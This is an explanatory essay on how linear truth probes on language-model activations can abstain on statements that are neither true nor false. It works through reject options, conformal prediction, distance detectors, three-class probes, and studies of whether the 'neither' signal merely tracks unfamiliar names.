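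Correlations alone cannot settle whether a probe's failure to abstain is a misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person who wears prisms over their eyes and reaches left for an object on the right. Their internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information alone gives no reason to call the error a misrepresentation. One influential response, teleosemantics, appeals to what a state evolved to do or has a history of doing successfully. If a probe was trained only on true and false statements, this approach favors counting it as mistaken when it gives a verdict on a statement that is neither. However, the approach doesn't distinguish truth from other properties that coincided with it in the training data.

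### Two probes with the same accuracy

A small invented example shows what abstention can reveal and why premise 4 can fail. Each activation consists of two numbers. Two linear probes, both with b = 0, differ only in the weight they put on the second number.

| Statements | Activation | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
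| Neither | (0, 3) | 0 | 1.5 |

On true and false statements, the probes give identical scores, so no accuracy test on such statements could distinguish them. The (1, 0) probe gives statements that are neither true nor false a score of 0, so a rule that abstains on scores between −0.5 and 0.5 would make it selective. The (1, 0.5) probe gives them a score of 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a 0.82 probability of being true, higher than the 0.73 it gives true statements.

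In the example, the second number is 0 for every true and false training statement, so any weight on it fits the training data equally well. The weight of 0.5 could therefore be left over from a random starting value, and penalising large weights during training would shrink it. A real probe has much more freedom of this kind. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 1,000 training statements, the weights can change along at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting any training score. A spurious correlation could also cause a failure to abstain. If the true training statements had been at (1, 1) and the false ones at (−1, −1), the second number would have coincided with truth, and a mean-difference probe would have put equal weight on both numbers.

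The (1, 0.5) probe's verdicts on statements that are neither true nor false depend only on the second number, which doesn't affect its verdicts on true and false statements. Premise 4 is therefore false for this probe, which tracks truth perfectly on true and false statements but gives arbitrary verdicts on the rest.

The extra weight can make a probe better at detecting truth. Suppose the true and false statements are scattered around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each number. Suppose also that the two numbers have a correlation of −0.5 within each group, so when the first is unusually low, the second tends to be high. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's mean-difference probe corrects for such correlations by whitening, which multiplies the difference between the group averages by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. Here, whitening changes the probe's direction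 from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5).

For example, the (1, 0) probe scores a true statement at (−0.2, 0.8) as −0.2 and classifies it as false, while the (1, 0.5) probe scores it as −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 and classifies it as true. If the scatter is normally distributed, this correction raises accuracy from 97.7% to 99.0%. The second number has the same average for true and false statements, so it is not a spurious cue and helps only by cancelling noise in the first. However, the (1, 0.5) probe still gives statements at (0, 3), which are neither true nor false, a score of 1.5, while the (1, 0) probe gives them 0. The (1, 0.5) probe is therefore more accurate but less selective.

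Harding uses probes as stand-ins for a model's later layers, because we don't know how those layers decode an activation. On her account, a model treats an input as having a certain label only if every successful and plausible probe gives it that label. The (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) probes are equally successful on true and false statements but disagree about the neither statements. By this standard, if both are plausible stand-ins, the 1.5 is no evidence that the model treats those statements as true.

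A failure to abstain shows that the probe's score depends on some feature that distinguishes statements that are neither true nor false from the ones it was trained on. This matters if ordinary statements can also vary in that feature. For example, the (1, 0.5) probe would give a true statement at (1, −3) a score of −0.5 and classify it as false. A failure to abstain is a good reason to look for such cases, but researchers have to find some before they can conclude that the probe misclassifies ordinary statements.

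Successful abstention also doesn't show that a probe detects truth. A probe might instead detect whether people commonly believe or disbelieve a statement. Nobody has an opinion about whether Staakess is in Marbate, so this probe could score the sentence near 0 and abstain, as a truth probe should. It would still label popular misconceptions "true", such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore go too far when they say that passing the selectivity test implies that the model has a mechanism that "correlates exclusively with veracity".

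The result also depends on which statements that are neither true nor false the test includes. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* lists "true or ambiguous" as a property a probe might detect instead of truth. Ambiguous sentences would reveal that a probe was detecting this property, but sentences with made-up names might not.

### Abstaining or filtering

There is a practical reason to require abstention, whatever a failure to abstain shows about the probe's inner workings. Researchers choose their test statements, but someone monitoring a model's output seldom knows which parts are suitable for a truth probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad placed a false statement inside a longer text that ended with a question mark. At the statement's full stop, their mean-difference probe correctly classified it as false. At the final question mark, the probe gave a score of 0.95 for "true". A user who didn't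 know where the statement ended couldn't have known which result to use.

Unsuitable inputs can also make a good probe much less useful. Suppose a user runs a probe on 600 true statements, 100 false ones and 300 that are neither. The probe correctly labels 95% of the true statements and 95% of the false ones, but it labels half of the remaining 300 "true". It therefore labels 570 + 5 + 150 = 725 statements "true", and only 79% of those labels are correct. Without the statements that are neither, 99% would be correct. The drop in accuracy is the same whether the 150 extra labels come from a spurious correlation or an unconstrained weight.

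The alternative is to leave the probe binary and put a separate filter in front of it. In the two-number example, a filter that rejects every activation whose second number is above 1.5 removes all the neither statements, and the two probes are then equally good on what remains. Even if the filter stopped only 90% of the 300 neither statements, and no true or false ones, 97% of the "true" verdicts would be correct. Developers could also test and improve the filter and the probe separately, and keep a direction like (1, 0.5) that separates true from false especially well.

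A filter can recognise most questions and commands from the text alone. Unsupported statements are harder to recognise, because "The city of Bissau is in Congo" looks the same whether or not a model has learned anything about Bissau. The filter would probably have to use the model's activations to catch these statements. Its developers would then have to establish whether it detects missing knowledge or something that tends to accompany it.

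## How can a probe be made to abstain?

The simplest way to make a binary probe abstain is to discard its output when the score is close to the threshold. Other methods choose the cut-off from data, compare the whole activation with the training examples, or train the probe on a third label. Each method works only if statements that are neither true nor false lie in a particular part of activation space.

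### A band around the threshold

Statisticians call the option of giving no verdict a reject option. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace the theory to two papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) uses a version in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right verdict and c for abstaining, where c is between 0 and 0.5. If the more likely label has probability p, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. The best rule is therefore to abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c. With two labels, p is never below 0.5, so the rule would never abstain if c were 0.5 or more.

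Suppose the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, so that the probe should abstain when p is below 0.8. If we treat the sigmoid value as the probability of "true", the probe should abstain on scores between −1.39 and 1.39. The four city statements in the first worked example scored 3, 2, −2 and −3, so they keep their verdicts. Unfortunately, the question "Where is Paris?", which scored −2, and the Staakess sentence, which scored 7, also keep theirs.

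Chow's rule assumes that p is the real probability that the label is right, but sigmoid values often aren't. Better calibration on true and false statements wouldn't solve the problem of neither statements. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs that could plausibly belong to either class, which usually lie near the boundary. Novelty rejection is for inputs unlike the training data, which can lie anywhere. Neither statements are novel to a binary probe, so a band around the threshold, which catches ambiguous inputs, can miss them.

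In the earlier example of two probes with the same accuracy, the one with weights (1, 0.5) gave true statements a score of 1 and neither statements a score of 1.5. Any band wide enough to include the neither statements would also have included every true one.

### Abstaining to raise accuracy

A reject option can be useful even if every input is true or false. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained a probe on simple factual statements and used it to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question and kept those that the probe rated more than 50% likely to be true. The filter kept 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct, compared with 55.29% before filtering.

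For every 10,000 answers, these percentages imply the following counts:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 5,141 | 2,885 | 8,026 |
| Discarded | 388 | 1,586 | 1,974 |
| All answers | 5,529 | 4,471 | 10,000 |

About 80% of the discarded answers were wrong, so the probe detected something useful. But the filter let through about 65% of the wrong answers.

Raising accuracy this way requires discarding a minimum share of the answers. If a fraction μ of the answers are wrong and the user will accept errors in at most a fraction α of those kept, the filter must discard at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them, a result by Kotte that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites. A perfect filter discards only wrong answers, so it keeps all the correct ones, a fraction 1 − μ of the total. These must make up at least 1 − α of what it keeps, so it can keep at most (1 − μ)/(1 − α) of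 the answers. For the trivia answers, a perfect filter could have reached 64.06% accuracy by discarding 13.7%, compared with the 19.7% that the probe discarded. Getting errors down to 10% would require discarding at least 38.6%.

*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) calls this aim accuracy rejection, in which the classifier abstains wherever a verdict would reduce accuracy below a chosen level, whether the input is ambiguous or new. Some researchers apply the idea to the language model itself. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) uses a truth probe to measure confidence while training a model to abstain.

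None of this tests selectivity, because a trivia answer that the filter discards is still right or wrong. The distinction also matters to users, who can check an atlas if a probe gives an uncertain result on whether Bissau is in Congo, but can't settle whether Staakess is in Marbate that way.

### Conformal prediction

The band from −1.39 to 1.39 depended on an invented cost and on sigmoid values that may mean little. Conformal prediction chooses the band's width from data instead. It produces a set of labels, which for a binary probe can contain "true", "false", both or neither of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add it to binary probes as follows:

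1. Set aside some true and false statements for calibration. The probe must not train on these, because it fits its training statements unusually well and would look more reliable than it is.
2. Give each calibration statement a strangeness score, exp(−y·s), where s is the probe's score and y is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false.
3. For a new statement, calculate how strange it would be if it were true, and then how strange it would be if it were false.
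4. Turn each result into a p-value, which is (1 + k)/(1 + n). Here n is the number of calibration statements and k is the number that are at least as strange as the new one.
5. Put a label in the set if its p-value is above 0.1. If the set doesn't contain exactly one label, abstain.

The product y·s is the statement's margin, which is positive if the probe puts the statement on the correct side of the boundary. A true statement with a score of 2 has a margin of 2 and a strangeness of exp(−2) = 0.14. A false statement with a score of 0.5 is on the wrong side, so it has a margin of −0.5 and a strangeness of exp(0.5) = 1.65.

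These steps reduce to a cut-off on the margin. With 99 calibration statements, the p-value is (1 + k)/100, which is above 0.1 only if k is at least 10. A label therefore enters the set only if at least ten calibration statements are as strange or stranger, meaning that their margins are as low as y·s or lower. This requires y·s to be at least m, the tenth-lowest calibration margin. With any reasonably large calibration set, m is roughly the 10th percentile of the margins. The exponential makes no difference, since only the order of the margins matters.

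The label "true" therefore enters the set if s ≥ m, and "false" enters if −s ≥ m. The result depends on whether m is positive or negative:

| | m = 0.8 | m = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| "True" enters the set if | s ≥ 0.8 | s ≥ −0.3 |
| "False" enters the set if | s ≤ −0.8 | s ≤ 0.3 |
| The probe abstains on scores | between −0.8 and 0.8 | between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| The set there contains | no label | both labels |

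If the probe misclassifies fewer than about 10% of the calibration statements, the cut-off is positive, so the probe can produce empty sets but not double ones. If it misclassifies more, the cut-off is negative and the reverse is true. Either way, it abstains on statements whose scores fall in a band around zero, as it would with an ordinary reject option. The method catches statements that are neither true nor false only if they fall between the true and false clusters, and many of those that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested did not.

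Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as novelty rejection and a double set as ambiguity rejection. That interpretation doesn't suit this strangeness score, because an empty set only means that the activation's score is close to zero. An activation unlike anything in the training data still gets a single label if its score is far from zero.

At a level of 0.1, even a probe that never makes a mistake abstains on about 10% of ordinary true and false statements, because m is defined so that about 10% of their margins lie below it. A level of 0.01 would reduce this to about 1%, but it would also narrow the band, so the probe would abstain on fewer neither statements.

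### What the 90% guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is popular because it guarantees that, at a level of 0.1, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. If we add a new statement with its correct label to the 99 calibration statements and rank all 100 by strangeness, the new statement is equally likely to take any rank, as long as it is of the same kind as the others. It therefore has a 10% chance of being among the ten strangest, which are the ones whose correct label the method leaves out.

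The guarantee requires the statements to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. It requires no other assumption about the model, the probe or the shape of the clusters. However, it holds only on average, so the sets might contain the correct label for 97% of true statements and only 83% of false ones.

The share of the probe's verdicts that are right can also be higher or lower than the guaranteed 90%, because the guarantee covers all sets and only single-label sets give a verdict. An empty set always leaves out the correct label, and a double set always includes it. Suppose exactly 10% of all sets miss the correct label. If 30% of the sets are double and the rest are single, all the misses are among the single sets, so 10/70, or 14%, of the verdicts are wrong. If 8% of the sets are empty and the rest are single, only 2/92, or 2%, of the verdicts are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated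 Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about methods that limit how often a model both answers and gets it wrong. Users can see whether the model has answered, so they would rather know how often its answers are right.

The guarantee doesn't apply to a statement that is neither true nor false, because neither label is correct and so no set can contain the correct one. Questions and made-up names also weren't in the binary probe's calibration data, so they aren't exchangeable with it. A probe could therefore give a confident verdict on every question without violating the guarantee. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that conformal prediction helps them recognise statements from a different distribution than the calibration data, but with this strangeness score that works only if the new statements happen to score near zero.

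The guarantee can also fail when every input is true or false. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and probes with less similar directions tended to transfer worse. Margins from trivia answers are therefore a poor basis for choosing a cut-off for arithmetic.

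### Distance from the training data

A cut-off on the score can't detect a difference that doesn't affect the score. In the first worked example, shifting the activation for "Paris is in France" to (11.5, −20) left its score at 3, although no training example was anywhere near that point. A detector that measures how far an activation lies from the training data would detect the shift.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if it is large compared with the usual spread in that direction. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) defines it as

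U = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the activation, μ is now the average training activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. (Strictly speaking, U is the square of the distance.)

In the whitening example, the true and false statements are scattered around (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With equal numbers of each, the training activations have an average U of 2, and an activation at the centre of the true cluster has a U of 0.8. The neither statements at (0, 3) have a U of 37.9, so a cut-off of 10 would remove them and keep nearly all the true and false statements.

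However, an activation at (0, 0), halfway between the clusters, has a U of 0, so this detector treats it as the most ordinary input possible. A band around the threshold would catch it. Each method detects inputs that the other misses, so a probe could use both.

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to detecting untruthful answers, so the purpose of abstaining is again accuracy. It measures how far each token in a model's answer lies from the tokens of high-quality answers, then averages the results. The high-quality answers stand in for the model's own training data, which is very large and usually secret.

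Distance is harder to measure with 4,096 numbers per activation. With fewer training statements than that, Σ has no inverse and the formula can't be used as it stands. One remedy is to keep only the directions in which the training activations vary most. But true and false statements may hardly vary in the direction that separates them from statements that are neither, and that direction would then be discarded. A distance detector also flags anything unusual, including a true statement in unfamiliar wording.

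Another option is to build an uncertainty estimate into the probe. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) describes a general probing method that separates uncertainty due to mixed labels from uncertainty due to a lack of relevant examples. A truth probe of this type could in principle abstain for either reason and report which one applied.

### A third label

The remaining approach is to include statements that are neither true nor false in the probe's training data. One of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's comparison probes does this with a simple method, learning the labels "true", "false" and "neither" from the activation at the last token. Their main probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), uses every token, so a user doesn't have to know where a claim ends.

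Multiple-instance learning is used when labels belong to groups of items, called bags, rather than to individual items. For example, if a bunch of keys opens a door, we know that at least one key fits, but not which one. If the bunch doesn't open the door, none of the keys fits. In sAwMIL, each statement is a bag and its tokens are the items.

The method trains three probes, called is-true, is-false and is-neither. For the is-true probe, true statements are the positive bags, and statements that are false or neither are the negative bags. Training has three stages.

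**Stage 1: a first guess from whole statements.** The method fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest possible gap between two groups. It aims for scores of at least +1 on one side and at most −1 on the other, with a penalty for falling short. In a negative bag, every token should score −1 or lower. In a positive bag of n tokens, only the average score matters, and it should be at least

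(2 − n)/n

This is the average if one token scores +1 and the other n − 1 score −1. For ten tokens, it is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. The requirement gets weaker as statements get longer, because one informative token affects the average less. It is weak even for ten tokens, since a statement in which every token scores −0.8 also meets it. The first stage therefore doesn't determine which tokens, if any, are positive.

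In stage 2, the method gives the tokens new labels. It scores all the tokens in the positive bags and selects the highest-scoring fraction, whose size the researchers choose. A token becomes a positive example if it is in this fraction and belongs to the part of the statement that completes the claim. All the other tokens become negative examples. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", only "Latvia" and the full stop can become positive examples.

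The third stage trains the final probe, an ordinary support vector machine, on the individual tokens with their new labels, without using which statement each token came from.

The top share in stage 2 comes from all the true statements together, so some statements may contribute no positive tokens. This is partly deliberate, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad don't assume that a model has learned every fact in their datasets, and they want to train on the statements with the strongest support. The drawback is that every token of a low-scoring true statement then counts as an example of "not true".

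The researchers also mark where each claim is completed, so sAwMIL doesn't find the relevant part of a sentence entirely by itself. They added this information to an earlier algorithm by Razvan Bunescu and Raymond Mooney, and sAwMIL needs it only during training. Because "The", "city" and "of" are always negative examples, the probes are trained to give them low scores, unlike a binary probe trained on last tokens.

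### Combining the three probes

The three probes produce three scores, and the softmax function turns these into values that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Conformal prediction then works much as before, but with a different strangeness score for each label:

(1 − (the label's value − the highest value among the other labels))/2

This is near 0 for a label that clearly wins, 0.5 for a tie and near 1 for a label that clearly loses. The table shows two invented statements.

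| Label | Statement A: score | Softmax value | Strangeness | Statement B: score | Softmax value | Strangeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| False | −1 | 0.04 | 0.87 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Suppose the calibration data puts the cut-off at 0.6, so the set includes every label with a strangeness of 0.6 or less. Statement A gets only the label "true", while statement B gets both "true" and "neither", so the probe gives no verdict on B. With a cut-off of 0.4, A would still get "true", and B would get an empty set.

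A three-class probe can therefore withhold "true" and "false" in two ways. It can predict "neither", which is a positive classification that can be right or wrong, or it can fail to settle on a single label. As *Set-valued classification* (2021) points out, sets of labels can express doubt more flexibly than a plain refusal. The set for statement B rules out "false", while a set containing "true" and "false" would suggest that the statement is one or the other without indicating which. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad treat both sets as abstentions.

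How researchers count these abstentions affects the results. If a binary probe's prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count the output as "neither", so abstaining on a true statement is an error. When they test sAwMIL with conformal sets on new subjects, they leave abstentions out of the score. Scored this way, probes trained on cities average a correlation of 0.82 on the other two datasets, compared with 0.63 when they have to classify every statement. The 0.63 figure is a fairer guide to how well the third label itself works.

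With a third label for statements that are neither true nor false, a probe can abstain on them even if they lie far from the true–false boundary. But a linear is-neither probe has to separate them from both true and false statements with a single flat boundary. This is impossible if they lie exactly between the true and false clusters, so they have to be displaced in some other direction. That requirement is easy to meet with 4,096 numbers per activation, and even a small consistent displacement may be enough.

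The more serious limitation is that the probe learns "neither" from particular examples. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's examples all contain made-up words, such as "Staakess" and "Marbate", so training gives the probe no direct information about statements concerning borderline cases of baldness, sea battles tomorrow or real but obscure cities. If these statements produce activations unlike those for statements with made-up words, the three-class probe may label them "true" or "false" as confidently as a binary probe would.

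## Is the "neither" signal only a sign of unfamiliar names?

Three-class probes learn the label "neither" from sentences with made-up words, such as the city name "Staakess", while the true and false statements contain only real words. The "neither" signal, meaning whatever in a model's activations leads such a probe to choose that label, could therefore be a sign of unfamiliar words and have nothing to do with truth. Researchers use selectivity to look for spurious correlations in binary probes, but their selectivity data may also contain one.

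Good results on a new subject don't rule out the possibility that the probe detects only unfamiliar names. A probe that learned "neither" from invented cities may recognise statements about invented drugs only because both contain made-up words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their neither statements "should be further validated", and suggest trying facts from after a model's training data ended, or texts that reflect people's own uncertainty.

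Such a probe might detect that the words are strange, that the model has no information about the city, that the model has too little support for the claim, or that the claim has no truth value. On Strawson's view of empty names, all four are true of the Staakess sentence, so testing more sentences like it can't show which one the probe responds to.

Odd spelling alone probably doesn't explain the "neither" signal. The true and false statements also include names that look strange in English, such as Székesfehérvár, and the invented names use much the same letter pairs as the real ones. But a probe could still rely on a word's absence from the model's training data.

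### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

Dies and colleagues tried to separate familiarity from truth by adding fictional statements to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's datasets on cities, medicine and word definitions. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is about the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, which probably appeared in a model's training data. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" contains only invented names. The researchers label both statements "neither". The two kinds should give similar results if the signal depends on a missing truth value, and different results if it depends on familiarity.

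To check that the fictional names really are more familiar, the researchers measured how probable a model finds the tokens in each statement's key terms, given the text before them. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Subject | True | Fictional | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.236 | 0.167 | 0.022 |
| Medicine | 0.378 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Word definitions | 0.104 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

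Fictional cities are almost 8 times as probable as invented ones, and fictional words are 11 times as probable, but in medicine the ratio is less than 2. Some of the fictional diseases come from a spoof medical guide, so models may have read very little about them.

The main experiment has three steps:

1. Train a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else, including the false, fictional and invented ones.
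2. Relabel one group, such as the invented statements, as true. Then train a new probe on the same activations.
3. Among held-out true statements, count those that the first probe labelled true and the second one doesn't. The researchers call these retractions, and they call changes in the other direction expansions.

They repeat this with all the fictional statements, and again with only those that are correct within their fiction. As a control, they relabel random vectors that have the same averages and spread as real activations. If the probe loses as many labels with random vectors as with invented statements, the losses can't be due to what the invented statements mean.

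The latest version, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters and adds a second set of invented statements to control for spelling. Many of the fictional words come from Dothraki and Na'vi, languages created for *Game of Thrones* and *Avatar*, and their letter pairs differ from those of English words. Any difference between fictional and invented statements might therefore come from spelling. The names in the second set have letter pairs similar to those of the fictional names but are just as unfamiliar as those in the first. The second set should behave like the fictional statements if spelling is responsible, and like the first set if familiarity is.

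The study's counts for all 21 models together give these losses, as a percentage of the statements that the first probe correctly labelled true:

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicine | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real terms | 0.8 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Invented, spelled like fictional terms | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Fictional | 2.2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Fictional, only if correct in the fiction | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
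| Random vectors | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The two invented sets give similar results in every subject, so spelling makes little difference. But familiarity has no consistent effect either. For cities, relabelling the fictional statements changes more of the probe's labels than relabelling the invented ones, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity explained the signal. For word definitions, the groups barely differ. Only medicine shows the expected pattern, and there the fictional names are hardly more familiar than the invented ones. Random vectors change about as many labels as invented statements do in medicine and word definitions, and more in cities.

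### A result that shrank

Earlier versions of the study reported a much larger effect. In the January 2026 version, which used 16 models and only the first invented set, the probes stopped labelling 32.7% of all true word definitions as true when invented words were relabelled as true. The loss was 4.1% for fictional words and 2.6% for random vectors. (The first version, from 2025, gave a total of 40% because it also counted labels gained.) Relabelling invented statements also caused the largest losses for cities and medicine.

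The comparable figure for invented words is now 4.1%. The five models added since January can't explain the drop, because the original 16 lost 3,233 labels in January and all 21, including those 16, now lose 522. The change must come from the data or from how the researchers trained the probes.

The second invented set may be part of the reason. It keeps the label "not true" when the first set becomes "true", so the probe can no longer just move its boundary to include all invented words. Group size may also have mattered, since the original data had 3,500 statements with invented words but only 2,448 fictional statements and 2,469 true ones.

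### A lost label and a lost belief

Dies and colleagues treat the probe's "true" labels as the model's beliefs. They draw on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who argued that rational beliefs should survive small changes in evidence. But relabelling gives the model no evidence, because it changes only the probe and leaves the model's activations the same.

The earlier two-number example shows how easily this can happen. True statements are centred on (1, 0), false ones on (−1, 0) and "neither" statements on (0, 3). Suppose there are equally many of each, and a simple mean-difference probe puts its boundary halfway between the two averages.

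| | Neither counts as "not true" | Neither counts as "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Direction w | (1.5, −1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Rule for "true" | first number − second > −0.5 | first number + second > 0.5 |
| Verdict on a true statement at (0.8, −0.5) | true | not true |
| Verdict on a true statement at (0.6, 1.3) | not true | true |

Both probes classify all three centres according to their labels, but the direction has turned by 90 degrees. One true statement is no longer classified as true, while another now is. When the researchers relabelled the first invented set in the real experiment, the city probes stopped accepting 97 true statements and started accepting 461 others.

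How many labels are lost also depends on the type of probe. With mean-difference probes on the same models, relabelling random vectors caused the loss of 40% of the labels for cities and 54% for medicine. The researchers reasonably attribute this to the probe's reliance on group averages, not to unstable beliefs in the models. The losses with sAwMIL could have a similar cause, although they are far smaller. The mean-difference results still give the familiarity explanation some support, because both invented sets led to more lost labels than the fictional statements did in all three subjects.

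A parallel test with prompts comes closer to measuring belief because it gives the model new information. Each model received a list of statements to treat as true and then judged others. In January, 36.3% of the true city statements lost their "true" verdict after a list of invented statements, compared with 26.1% after a list of fictional ones. The gaps were smaller in medicine (27.1% against 24.6%) and word definitions (21.4% against 18.4%).

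These figures are shares of all true statements, including those that the models never accepted. Of the city statements that the models accepted without a list, they stopped accepting 59% after reading invented statements and 43% after reading fictional ones, so both lists had a large effect. The latest version adds a control list of true statements from other subjects, and invented statements still often cause the models to stop accepting the most statements. This is better evidence that unfamiliar content affects models differently from fiction. However, a model told to accept a hundred meaningless sentences might also become unsure of what the prompt means by "true".

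### Close on average but easy to separate

In the earlier versions, Dies and colleagues also measured how far apart the groups lie in activation space. For each number in the activation, they calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one group's values would have to move, on average, to match another's. They then averaged these distances over all the numbers. Invented statements were fairly close to true and false ones, while fictional statements were further away.

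That result doesn't mean that a three-class probe would struggle to pick out invented statements, because an average over thousands of numbers can be small even when the groups differ clearly. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for invented and factual statements differ by 0.1 in every number. The average Wasserstein distance is only 0.1, and no single number separates the groups well.

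A probe can add up the small differences. If it gives each number a weight of 1/64, its score still has a standard deviation of 1, but the groups' average scores differ by 4,096 × 0.1/64 = 6.4. If the numbers are normally distributed, a boundary halfway between the groups misclassifies fewer than one statement in a thousand. Real activations are not independent, so the gain would usually be different, but a small average distance doesn't show that a probe will separate the groups poorly.

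For the same reason, these distances can't show which feature a probe uses. The average distance would look much the same whether invented statements differed from factual ones in familiarity, in support or in both.

### What models register about names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked directly for signs of familiarity using sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or feature, corresponds to something recognisable in the text.

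The researchers collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an online database. They asked two Gemma 2 models to complete facts about them, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for features active at the last token of known names and inactive for unknown ones, or the reverse, and excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. In the middle layers, they found features that distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of entity.

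The unknown entities in this dataset are real, but the unknown-entity feature also activates on some invented names made of ordinary words, such as a player called Wilson Brown, a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The feature was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. A model can therefore represent an entity as unknown even when every word in its name is familiar.

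These features also affect what the models do. On 100 questions about unknown entities, with random features strengthened as a comparison, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Removing the unknown-entity direction made it refuse much less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to describe. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

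Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. Some parts of the model normally attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, but they do so less when the unknown-entity feature is strong, even for known entities.

More recently, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared famous, obscure and invented names in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used 42 names of each kind in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each name appeared in a short question such as "Who is …? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka read the activations at the end of the question, before the model started to answer.

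He used linear probes and a simpler measure that needs no labelled examples. The simpler measure calculates how concentrated a layer's activity is. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is pᵢ = aᵢ²/Σaⱼ², and the concentration is Σpᵢ². This equals 1 if a single neuron does everything and 0.01 if 100 neurons contribute equally. Brzezinka also tried the entropy of the same shares and reported whichever worked better. The AUROC ranges for athletes across the four models were:

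| Names compared | Linear probe | Concentration or entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.99–1.00 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Famous and obscure | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.82–0.91 | 0.70–0.82 |

The models' activations separate famous athletes equally well from obscure athletes and from invented ones, so the signal doesn't depend on made-up names. Obscure and invented names are harder to tell apart. Some of the measured separation between them may be chance, since choosing the best layer can yield an AUROC of about 0.7 even with shuffled labels. The rest may reflect the form of the invented names or some slight knowledge of the obscure athletes.

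The familiarity signal also carries over between categories. Probes trained on one category and tested on another averaged an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. A three-class probe that detected only familiarity could therefore work on new subjects, just as a probe that detected missing truth values would.

### Knowing a name and knowing a fact

A model can recognise a name even when it can't reliably answer a question about the person. Brzezinka had each model answer the question about each famous athlete five times. By a strict standard, the smallest model got all five answers right for none of the 42 athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Yet even the smallest model's activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. The models hardly ever acted on this information. Of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals and one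 was hedged.

Within the famous group, Brzezinka tried to separate the athletes that a model described correctly from those it got wrong. The results were inconsistent. The best linear probe, on the largest model, reached 0.93, but the "wrong" group had only nine athletes. Some other probes did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

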